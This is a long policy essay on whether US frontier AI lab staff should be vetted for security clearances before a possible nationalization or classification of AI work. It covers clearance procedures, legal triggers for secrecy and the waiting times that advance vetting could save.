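# Vetting frontier AI staff in advance of nationalization or classification

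## What pre-clearing means and who has proposed it

Pre-clearing frontier AI staff means investigating the people who build the most capable AI systems, and granting them security clearances where the rules allow, before they are needed for classified work. A security clearance is a government finding that a person can be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. Most of these people work for a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few of them have had a reason to seek a clearance.

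That could change quickly if the US government took ownership or direct control of frontier AI development (nationalization), or ordered the companies to keep their research secret and show it only to cleared people (classification). From that day, staff without clearances would have to stop working on the restricted parts. The choice is between vetting lab staff now and waiting until a takeover or secrecy order makes it necessary. Waiting requires no money or effort today and spares thousands of people an intrusive inquiry that may prove unnecessary, and a president could always try to shorten the usual steps in an emergency. Starting early would finish the slowest part of the work before anyone needed the result.

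### How a US clearance works

A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor that already does classified work, sponsors them and states that the job requires access to classified information. The sponsor then invites the candidate to fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages that covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, who for most agencies come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the candidate and people who know them. During this process, the government may grant an interim clearance, which is temporary eligibility based on the early checks.

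An adjudicator then weighs the file against thirteen published guidelines, including ones on foreign influence, money troubles and drug use. A favorable decision makes the person eligible for access at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. The person must first sign a secrecy agreement that still binds them after the job ends. Whoever controls a particular secret then decides whether the person needs to know it. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person stays eligible, and a bad result can reopen the case.

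Pre-clearing can at most produce a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Access itself is permission to see particular information, and it also requires a need to know and a signed agreement. Before a trigger such as nationalization or classification, the project that would hold the secrets does not exist, so nobody can have a need to know them.

Pre-clearing staff also does not clear the company they work for. A company needs its own facility clearance, which is a government finding that it may hold or work with classified information. Before granting one, officials look at who owns the company, whether its senior managers hold clearances, and how it would store and handle secrets. A researcher with Top Secret eligibility still cannot do classified work at an ordinary office desk. If her employer has no facility clearance and no approved rooms or networks,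 she can do the work only at another organization's site.

Preparation can stop well short of a clearance. It has four natural stopping points, and each leaves less work for when nationalization or classification is triggered than the one before.

| Preparation | What exists beforehand | What remains to do after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A list of names | Who would be needed, where they work, their citizenship | Sponsorship, questionnaire, investigation, adjudication, secrecy agreement, need-to-know decision |
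| Completed forms | Answers to the questionnaire, ready to submit | Sponsorship, an update of the answers, then everything from the investigation on |
| A finished investigation | A file that an adjudicator can read | Adjudication, secrecy agreement, need-to-know decision |
| A granted clearance | Eligibility on record, with continuous vetting | Secrecy agreement if unsigned, need-to-know decision |

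A company can draw up the list itself and ask staff to draft their answers to Standard Form 86, which is public. Only the government can open an investigation, and whether it may do so for someone with no classified job lined up is a difficult legal question. All of these preparations also go out of date. People change jobs, marry, borrow money and travel, so a completed form may be inaccurate within months.

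### The argument, and where its parts come from

Reduced to premises, the case for pre-clearing runs like this:

1. A trigger is plausible within the next few years.
2. Clearing people takes months.
3. The experts whom a state project would need work in the companies.
4. Stopping work until those experts have clearances would be costly, and so would running the project with uncleared people.
5. Vetting them early is cheap by comparison.

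If all of that holds, the government should begin vetting staff now. Like buying insurance, this means paying a modest sum today to protect against a large loss that may never come. Nobody appears to have made this argument at length, but its parts can be found across proposals for securing AI labs, most of them written with Chinese espionage in mind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a major source of the belief that nationalization or classification is coming. He predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project" in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series he published in June 2024. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work. It is too early to check the forecast. Other writers treat the event as a scenario to plan for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*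 (2025) analyzes how to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. Such planning is useful, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

Aschenbrenner wrote that in 2024 thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought only a few dozen people needed the details of any one breakthrough at any one lab, and that a company could vet them, separate them from other staff and watch them closely. For the later stage, when foreign intelligence services turn their full effort on AI, he wanted all research staff to work in rooms built for classified intelligence, with security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He added that he was not one of the people behind the clearance system and could not give a proper account of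 what it would take.

Aschenbrenner's argument about timing bears most directly on pre-clearing. Some in the labs object that strict security slows research. He replied that the government will sooner or later demand a crackdown anyway, and that imposing extreme measures "from a standing start" would hurt far more than building them up step by step. That reasoning applies well to vetting, because investigations take time however well funded they are. Still, he was arguing for working security now, against spies he believed could already get in. He did not propose keeping a pool of cleared people ready for a project that does not yet exist. His favorite precedent is a case of early secrecy that relied on persuasion among colleagues, without clearances. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, pressed by Leo Szilard, withheld his measurements on graphite, and the German bomb program, misled by a faulty measurement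 of its own, settled on heavy water instead.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closest to an explicit case for pre-clearing. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from lab researchers to former special forces operators, about how the United States could build and protect a national project to develop superintelligence. They conclude that everyone working on such a project would need to be cleared. They expect the country to realize suddenly that it needs a project, and then to wish it had spent more time preparing. Several security professionals told them that the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is too slow.

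Together, those three statements nearly imply pre-clearing, but Harris and Harris do not quite draw that conclusion. Their clearance recommendations concern the staff of a project the government has already decided to have, and they mostly stress the urgency of data centers and chips, which have lead times of years. For personnel, they want an entirely different process, in which private firms would do much of the checking and the government would certify the results, probably under an executive order. The same order would let labs hire and dismiss people based on those results. They would also greatly expand the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see some classified material, because one senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad.

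Their evidence is hard to check because much of it comes from unnamed people, parts of the text are redacted, and it gives no number of days for "too slow". They report that investigators make little use of openly available information, do not check foreign sources in the original language, and can miss a criminal record when someone moves from one county to another. If they are right about the quality of the process as well as its speed, pre-clearing thousands of people through it would produce many clearances that deserve less confidence than their holders and employers would place in them. Slowness is a reason to start the existing process early, but poor quality is a reason to fix it first.

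LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) is a second source for the premises about delay and about where the experts work, though it deals with how the government could bring in outside AI talent during a national security crisis. It finds clearance timelines and requirements badly suited to doing that at scale, partly because many of the posts would require clearances that only US citizens can obtain. It also reports that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. That figure measures how long it takes to make someone a government employee, which is separate from the wait for a clearance, so it would not apply to a researcher who stayed on her company's payroll through a takeover.

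None of these writers estimates the cost of early vetting to support the claim that it is cheap. The best support for that claim is an argument about options from Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report that defined five security levels for AI systems. The highest, Security Level 5, should withstand the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort of two or three years to create what he calls optionality. The United States would develop the means to reach that level quickly, without necessarily deploying all of them at once. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

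Two of Nevo's proposals concern staff. In the first, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work with DCSA to design screening for AI personnel who have access to sensitive systems. Nevo wants the screening to balance security with efficient hiring. He accepts that it may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. In the second, the intelligence agencies would speed up clearances for key people in industry so that officials can share classified warnings with them. This is a modest form of pre-clearing, since it covers the people who need to hear about threats, perhaps a security chief and a few executives, but not the research staff whom a state project would have to keep at work.

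Pre-clearing can fairly be described as a measure that is meant to provide optionality, but the comparison with Nevo's program is loose. A hardware design can be shelved until someone wants it, whereas screening affects people immediately. They list their foreign relatives, investigators call their former colleagues, and some of them fail. Nevo's assurance about the pace of AI progress applies to developing tools and should not be extended to investigating a few thousand researchers.

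Aschenbrenner and Nevo want vetting mainly to counter espionage, while Harris and Harris also want it to prepare for a future project. Vetting against spies is useful whether or not a trigger ever comes, and a company can do much of it alone and immediately by deciding who may access model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model). Vetting to prepare for a project helps only if the trigger comes, and it is of little use unless it produces a file that a government adjudicator will accept. A plan that is presented as urgent because of espionage but designed to prepare for a project would therefore be using the threat of spies to justify a pool of cleared staff who may never be needed.

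### What the government has offered

Official policy on pre-clearing so far consists of one phrase in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI in national security, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gives the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly attackers probe AI systems, joint security research, better protection of data centers, and technical support of the kind defense suppliers receive.

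"Willing" and "may" are the words to notice. No company has to take part, and no agency has to offer help with vetting in particular. Nobody receives a clearance under section 4(c), and nationalization appears nowhere in the memorandum. The kind of help is open too. An agency could check names against intelligence files, advise a company's own security office, or sponsor staff for full investigations, and the wording would fit any of these. Only the last would produce anything like a pre-cleared workforce. (In section 5(b) Trump also ordered work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, which is a separate scheme.)

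Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the partnerships as voluntary, but it raises the question of whether participation in the reserve will become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The same question applies to vetting. In the memorandum, Trump also directed officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so a company with large defense contracts might well feel pressure to agree.

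Some readers have taken the vetting phrase as good news for foreign staff. In *Vetting foreign AI talent*, published in Just Security in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel argue for vetting people according to the risk of their role, so that labs can keep recruiting abroad. They had a recent example in Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department had required a license before any foreign person could use two of the company's models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Khawam and Schnabel think government help with vetting would be most valuable in keeping such employees at work. Their proposal is related to pre-clearing but covers almost the opposite group, since pre-clearing would begin with citizens, who can hold clearances, and most foreign staff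 cannot.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and as of mid-November no agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership with an AI company. The White House's Super Intelligence Force first met in October and formed committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, which lists none on personnel vetting. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members discussed cyberattacks and standards for reporting safety incidents at a meeting on 12 November, and it doesn't mention staff either. This is weak evidence that nothing is happening, because agencies can help a company check its employees without telling the press, and Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

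The companies have meanwhile been hiring their own security experts. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised counter-intelligence roles, most paying between $200,000 and $500,000, and that a former deputy director of the CIA has joined Anthropic's national security advisory council. These experts can find a spy or turn away a risky applicant, but they cannot make anyone eligible to see classified information, which is why Harris and Harris want the government to certify private checks.

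Public demand for vetting has also grown since October, for reasons that have little to do with preparing a workforce. Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). They accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not call it state-sponsored. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer of the advocacy group Humans First warns about the amount of sensitive information AI companies hold, and her group wants their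 foreign employees scrutinized.

The accused engineer is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Non-citizens cannot hold an ordinary clearance, so a drive to pre-clear citizens would have missed him. A review limited to foreign persons as US export law defines them would also have missed him, because that definition excludes permanent residents. The screening by access that Nevo proposes would have covered him if his job involved sensitive systems, but it is impossible to say whether it would have found anything.

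## Which events would require a cleared workforce

Lab staff need clearances only if the government classifies the information they work with. That decision is separate from taking ownership of a company or regulating what it builds, though public debate tends to conflate the three. The government could own an AI company and publish everything it learned, or forbid a training run without classifying any of the work. It could also classify research at a privately owned company, as it does with defense contractors. Nationalization would therefore create a need for clearances only if, and when, the government also classified the company's work.

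### Takeovers, shares and contracts

In a full nationalization, the government would buy or seize the companies, and their researchers would become public employees or work for a contractor that ran the labs. This change alone would not require clearances. In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim describes calls for a larger public role in computing and data infrastructure, modeled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that is publicly owned but not secret. But a government that took over the labs for national security would almost certainly classify some of their work.

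Staff who handled the secret parts would then need matching clearances. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules on classification, reserves Top Secret for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret for "serious damage". By that test, the weights of the strongest models would probably be Top Secret and much of the engineering around them Secret. Officials could also set up a special access program, which adds requirements beyond the usual ones for information at the same classification level. If the government required clearances for everyone on such a project, as Harris and Harris want, even people who never see the weights would need them.

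How much warning staff would get depends on who acts. If Congress had to pass a law, the debate would probably take months, but a president acting alone might give no notice. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills by executive order. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure within two months, but the mills spent most of that time under federal control.

A centralized project run with the companies would affect the staff assigned to it in much the same way, but would not affect other staff. The companies would keep their shareholders and keep selling ordinary products, while some of their researchers did classified work under contract. Staff would get months of warning if the project needed a new secure site, but perhaps only weeks if it began in the companies' existing data centers.

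*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes the Defense Production Act as a possible way to create a centralized project without literal nationalization. Under the Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defense, and can control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. A president might use the second power to direct so much computing hardware to the government's project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The Act's wording appears to allow this, but whether it would work in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

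A compulsory order does not by itself classify anything. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training and testing of their largest models, and nobody at the labs needed a clearance to comply. An order giving federal cyber defenders priority access to a commercial model would not require clearances either. If the work were classified, the people doing it would need clearances at the level the contract set, possibly with only days of notice. A company without a facility clearance could not lawfully do the work until it got one, and the order would leave less time to get clearances without making them easier to get.

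Government shares without control would require no clearances. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one version, a "Public Wealth Fund", OpenAI would donate shares to the government, but Anthropic was staying out (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). A shareholder is entitled to dividends and perhaps a vote, but doesn't own the company's trade secrets. Kim distinguishes nonvoting shares, which would pass AI profits to citizens, from golden shares, which would give a government a veto when public safety is threatened. Officials who used such a veto might rely on classified intelligence and need clearances themselves. The company's researchers would need clearances only if officials had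 to explain the decision to them.

Companies usually need cleared staff for classified contracts, which the clearance system is designed to support. An agency specifies the work and the clearance level, the company names the people who will do the work, and the agency sponsors them. Negotiations usually take months, so the company can anticipate the need.

A small version of this trigger already exists. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and companies take part voluntarily. Employees would need a clearance to learn the classified thresholds or discuss classified results with the NSA, but probably only a small team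 at each company would have to do either.

### How private research could become classified

The most disruptive trigger would be a decision to make secret what the labs already know. For most private research, officials cannot do this under current rules. Executive Order 13526 allows classification only if four conditions hold:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
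3. It falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

Frontier AI would easily fit the order's categories of classifiable information, which include cryptology, the capabilities of systems relating to national security, and scientific or technological matters relating to it. The order forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security, or classifying anything to restrain competition, but neither limit would prevent the government from classifying a model that can break into power grids.

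The second condition is the obstacle, because the government does not own a training method that a lab's employees developed with private money, and it neither produced nor commissioned the method. The method could then meet the condition only by being under the government's "control", a word the order does not define. The 1995 order it replaced defined control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. On that reading, control covers an agency's own information when someone else holds it, but not a private company's inventions. A president's lawyers could argue for a broader meaning, particularly if the government had a veto over the company's decisions.

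The government can meet the condition without taking over a company. If an agency pays for research, the results are produced for the government and it can classify them. If the NSA tests a model, it has produced the findings and can classify them while the model stays unclassified. The company's engineers could then be barred from reading a report on a weakness in their own product. Material the government supplies can also make a company's work classified. Anyone who restates classified information "in new form" must carry over the original markings, so a model trained on classified files could plausibly become classified along with its outputs. In each of these cases the company has chosen to work with the government and can decide beforehand which staff will be subject to the rules.

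The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the main exception, because it makes some information secret from the moment anyone creates it, whoever that person works for. This "born secret" information covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them and the use of that material to generate energy. People need a clearance from the Department of Energy or another authorized agency to see it. Executive Order 13526 leaves these rules in place. They affect AI labs because a model that worked out a new weapon design could generate born-secret information on a private server. A lab that tests its models for nuclear knowledge may therefore already need a few cleared staff. The Act doesn't cover ordinary model weights or training methods.

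The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions in which the government has no stake, but only through the patent system. If a defense agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An AI company can avoid such an order by not filing for patents and keeping its methods as trade secrets. A secrecy order also differs from classification in that people who already know about the invention are forbidden to disclose it but don't generally need a clearance.

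A general born-secret rule for AI would therefore need an act of Congress. The president could remove the ownership condition from the executive order by issuing a new one, but executive orders apply mainly to the government's own officials and contractors. Prosecutors would need a statute to punish a researcher who has never signed a secrecy agreement or worked on a government contract.

That statute would have to define what is secret, which is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Few people outside weapons programs needed to know how to design a nuclear weapon, but frontier AI shares most of its mathematics and software with widely sold products. Congress might define the secret category by the computing power used to train a model or by what the model can do. It would also have to name an agency to run the system, set penalties, create a way to lift secrecy, and decide whether to compensate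 companies that could no longer sell their products.

The transition clause would matter most to staff. Unless the law gave them provisional permission, uncleared researchers could not lawfully discuss their own results with colleagues. A sensible Congress would include a grace period, and a long enough one would remove most of the need to clear staff in advance.

The courts might also object. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It won a preliminary order, then dropped the case when another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether a born-secret rule can bind a private citizen who used public sources. AI companies could afford to litigate that question again. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, though. It passed the Patriot Act about six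 weeks after the September 11 attacks, so staff should not assume that a year of hearings would precede a new law.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

Foreign employees at Anthropic have already lost access to their own company's models overnight, without a takeover or a classification order. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department letter required a license for any release of Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to a foreign person, wherever that person was, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The requirement also applied to foreign employees in the United States because, as Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security, US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

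Even if the government had cleared every eligible person at Anthropic by 11 June, the same people would have lost access on 12 June, because the rule depended on nationality. It barred a French engineer from using the models but not an American engineer who had no clearance. The French engineer could not have obtained an ordinary clearance beforehand, and the limited authorization that lets some non-citizens see classified material would not have replaced an export license.

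Other preparations would have worked better. If the company had linked each account to a verified nationality or immigration status, it might have kept the models running for everyone the letter did not cover. It could also have drafted license applications. Khawam and Schnabel say that each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and that the employee must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. A lab with hundreds of foreign researchers could start that paperwork now without asking any agency to investigate anyone.

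The timing also suggests that official statements of policy are a limited guide to what the government will do. Trump's order of 2 June contained what National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two models. This was legally consistent with the order, because Trump had only ruled out reading a licensing power into the order itself, and the department used its separate authority over exports. But a company executive who relied on the administration's evident dislike of licensing would have been unprepared. The settlement covered only those two models, and the department could send a similar letter about the next one.

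### How likely the triggers are

Politicians from both parties have often discussed public ownership in 2026. Lichtenberg presents Trump's remarks on government stakes as an endorsement of the logic Senator Bernie Sanders had set out days earlier. Opposition has been just as broad. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects state control on principle, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the government stakes in private companies. Most of this debate is about who should share the profits. It is poor evidence for clearing staff in advance, because a government could take a 10% stake in every lab without classifying any of their work.

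Full nationalization has advocates too. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want it left to oligarchs. He wants public control of dangerous companies, which is a different aim from keeping their research secret. A centralized project has had more official support. *Safety Features* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would surely be classified, but Congress has not created one in the two years since.

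By the end of November the most detailed proposals were for regulation. On November 30 Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A new model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor. Anthropic had earlier drafted a bill that seems to have addressed much higher stakes. The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also gives a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

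None of this would require lab staff to hold clearances. If a regulator blocks a training run, the researchers stop work whether they are cleared or not. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* contrasts Amodei's plan with a stricter bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligence. That bill would not require clearances either, because the work would be illegal. Regulation could still lead to secrecy indirectly, if the government ran the safety tests and classified the results. Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside the labs with access like an employee's. If a lab then took on classified work, evaluators who had to see it would need clearances as well.

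Even the regulation may not arrive soon. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the new plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

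Compulsory secrecy has attracted much less public discussion, but it is the event for which a large cleared workforce would matter most. Recent events show how pressure for it could build. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Had it been practical, officials would have had strong reasons to hide it. Cryptology is one of the eight categories in the executive order, yet unless Anthropic had done the work for the government, officials would have had to rely mainly on asking the company to keep it secret. A case like that could persuade Congress to let them compel secrecy. Ya Libnan also reposts a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their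 most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If those models stay inside the companies, they would be easier to make secret than models with millions of users.

The Super Intelligence Force should give a better indication soon. Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. It will also work out what role the federal government should play. Its members include Jay Clayton, who sets policy for security clearances across the government as director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's technology chief, and the head of the federal personnel office. The force therefore has the right officials to start pre-clearing lab staff if it wanted to. But it is also meant to consult consumers, public interest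 groups and religious organizations, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) notes, which is an unlikely way to prepare a secret project. The administration has also favored voluntary safeguards so far.

Explicit probabilities are scarce in this debate. Aschenbrenner gave a date for a government project, 2027 or 2028, but no odds with it. *Safety Features* reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of centralization and takes no position. A planner who needs a number will have to choose one, and should be careful about which event it describes. Suppose someone puts the chance of a government takeover by the end of 2028 at 20 percent. If only half of the possible takeovers would make lab research secret, and only half of those would come too suddenly for ordinary clearances, the chance of the event that pre-clearing is meant for is 5 percent. These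 figures are purely illustrative, but the steps between them are real, and arguments for pre-clearing tend to skip them. (Vetting might itself make a takeover more likely, which would complicate the sum.)

Over the next few years, more classified contracts are close to certain, and another sudden export restriction is likely enough to plan for. A secret government project is possible but would need a decision that no one in power has announced. A born-secret law looks even less likely unless there is a disaster or a frightening discovery.

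### The triggers compared

The levels and warning times below are estimates, since no agency has published a plan for any of these events.

| Trigger | Who would need a clearance | Likely level | Warning | Signs by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Staff who handle weights, methods or unreleased models; perhaps everyone | Top Secret for the core, Secret for much of the rest | Months by statute, possibly none by executive order | Calls from commentators |
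| Centralized project run with companies | Staff assigned to the project | Mostly Top Secret, perhaps in a special access program | Weeks to months | A 2024 recommendation to Congress |
| Government shares without control | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Trump raised the idea in June |
| Defense Production Act order | Nobody, unless the work ordered is classified | Set by the contract | Days | Discussed as a route to a centralized project |
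| Classified contract | Staff named for the work | Set by the contract | Usually months | Classified testing of models, ordered in June |
| New "born secret" law for AI | Everyone who works with the covered information, at any company | Set by the law | Weeks to months, plus any grace period | Absent from the main proposals of 30 November |
| Secrecy order on a patent application | Generally nobody | None | Weeks or months after filing | Companies can avoid it by not filing |
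| Power to block training or release | Nobody at the labs, unless test results are classified | None | Months, while Congress debates | Amodei's proposal of 30 November |
| Export license rule | Nobody; foreign persons would need licenses | None | None | Imposed on Anthropic on 12 June, lifted on 30 June |

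## How much delay advance vetting would remove

An employee of a defense contractor who applies for a first Top Secret clearance now waits about eight months on average, and several of the triggers above would give far less warning than that. Eight months is an upper limit on the delay that advance vetting would remove, because a government in a hurry can let people start work based on early checks, clear the most important people first, or let everyone keep working while it investigates them. The buildings and computers for a secret project may also take longer to prepare than its staff.

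### How long clearances take

Contractor figures fit lab staff best, since most staff would work for a contractor under any arrangement short of direct government employment. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who hold clearances, reported DCSA's newest averages after the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. A first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 to adjudicate it. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days, of which 117 are adjudication. Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels.

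Figures for the whole government are lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, gives averages of 148 days for a Top Secret case and 85 for a Secret case in January to March 2026. Those averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They also mix contractors with a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs notes, and recruits tend to be young, with short histories to check. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the council had published the same two numbers a quarter earlier as projections, so they may not be final. For October to December 2025, the council gave 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret.

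| Average in days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases, newest figures | 197 | 243 |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| DCSA investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| DCSA investigation only, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 | 49 | 67 |

The last two rows imply an average for the slowest investigations. If all Top Secret investigations averaged 82 days and the fastest 90% averaged 67, the slowest 10% must have averaged about 217 days, because 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82. The same calculation gives about 129 days for Secret. Adjudication takes additional time. Investigations tend to take longer when someone has lived abroad or has close relatives there, so many of the labs' naturalized researchers would probably fall in the slowest 10%.

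The Energy Department, whose national laboratories would be an obvious place for a secret AI project, runs its own clearance system. Its Q clearance is roughly equivalent to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret. A first L clearance took 96 days in early 2025 (ClearanceJobs, 2025). The published figures for a first Q clearance are older, and ClearanceJobs gave 109 days for early 2023. In 2018, the department's contractors waited 385 days for Top Secret cases, excluding the slowest tenth (ClearanceJobs, 2018). The populations may not match exactly, but a fall from 385 days to 109 suggests that the wait depends more on the backlog than on the work each case needs.

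GAO, the audit office of Congress, has found the official timeliness data unreliable. According to Jones, the auditors checked 42 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. The sample was not meant to represent the whole government, and the agencies told GAO that they had corrected the calculation for data from fiscal 2025 on. Small discrepancies remain. For the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations in April to June 2026, the council's main report gives 67 days and its supplement 60.

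The size of the backlog is also uncertain. The main report shows 121,000 open investigations at DCSA, but the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows over 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. The council attributes the rise to requests from the military and other agencies, and to follow-up on alerts about current clearance holders. It does not explain why the two totals differ.

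On either count, 2,000 lab employees would add less than 2 percent to the open cases. Dividing the number of open cases by the time each one takes gives a rough estimate of at least 10,000 completed cases a week. At that rate, the whole research staff of the leading labs would be about a day's work. But many of those cases are simpler than a Top Secret investigation, and investigators around San Francisco would have to do most of the interviews for lab staff. DCSA's predecessor dealt with a similar problem in 2018 by "hubbing", or sending extra investigators to places with many urgent cases, such as Los Alamos. The Energy Department would find it harder to cope alone. It reported 3,139 decisions in one quarter of 2023, so 2,000 extra people would take it about eight weeks at its usual rate.

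Officials might not move 2,000 people to the front of the queue even if they could. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Waiting times might fall sharply before any trigger comes. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported in June that DCSA was using AI to make many small decisions and pass the results to a person. But average times for contractors that quarter were still months long, and GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025, before this year's improvement. Still, if automation did cut the whole process to a few days, clearing staff in advance would save little time.

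### What each kind of preparation would save

The contractor averages show what each of the four stopping points described earlier is worth. For a first Top Secret clearance they come out like this:

| Ready before the trigger | Days saved | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| A list of names | Few or none | About 243 |
| Completed forms | Up to 20, plus the time spent filling them in | About 223 |
| A finished investigation | About 117 | About 126 |
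| A granted clearance | About 243 | A briefing and a signature |

Filling out the forms in advance would save less time than their length suggests. Jones reports that, by GAO's count, people spend up to 15 days on the questionnaire, and official processing times don't include those days. Agencies also reject 2.9 percent of submissions for missing fingerprints and similar errors, and each rejection adds about 12 days. A company that checked its employees' drafts in advance could avoid most of this delay at almost no cost, but its staff would still wait seven months.

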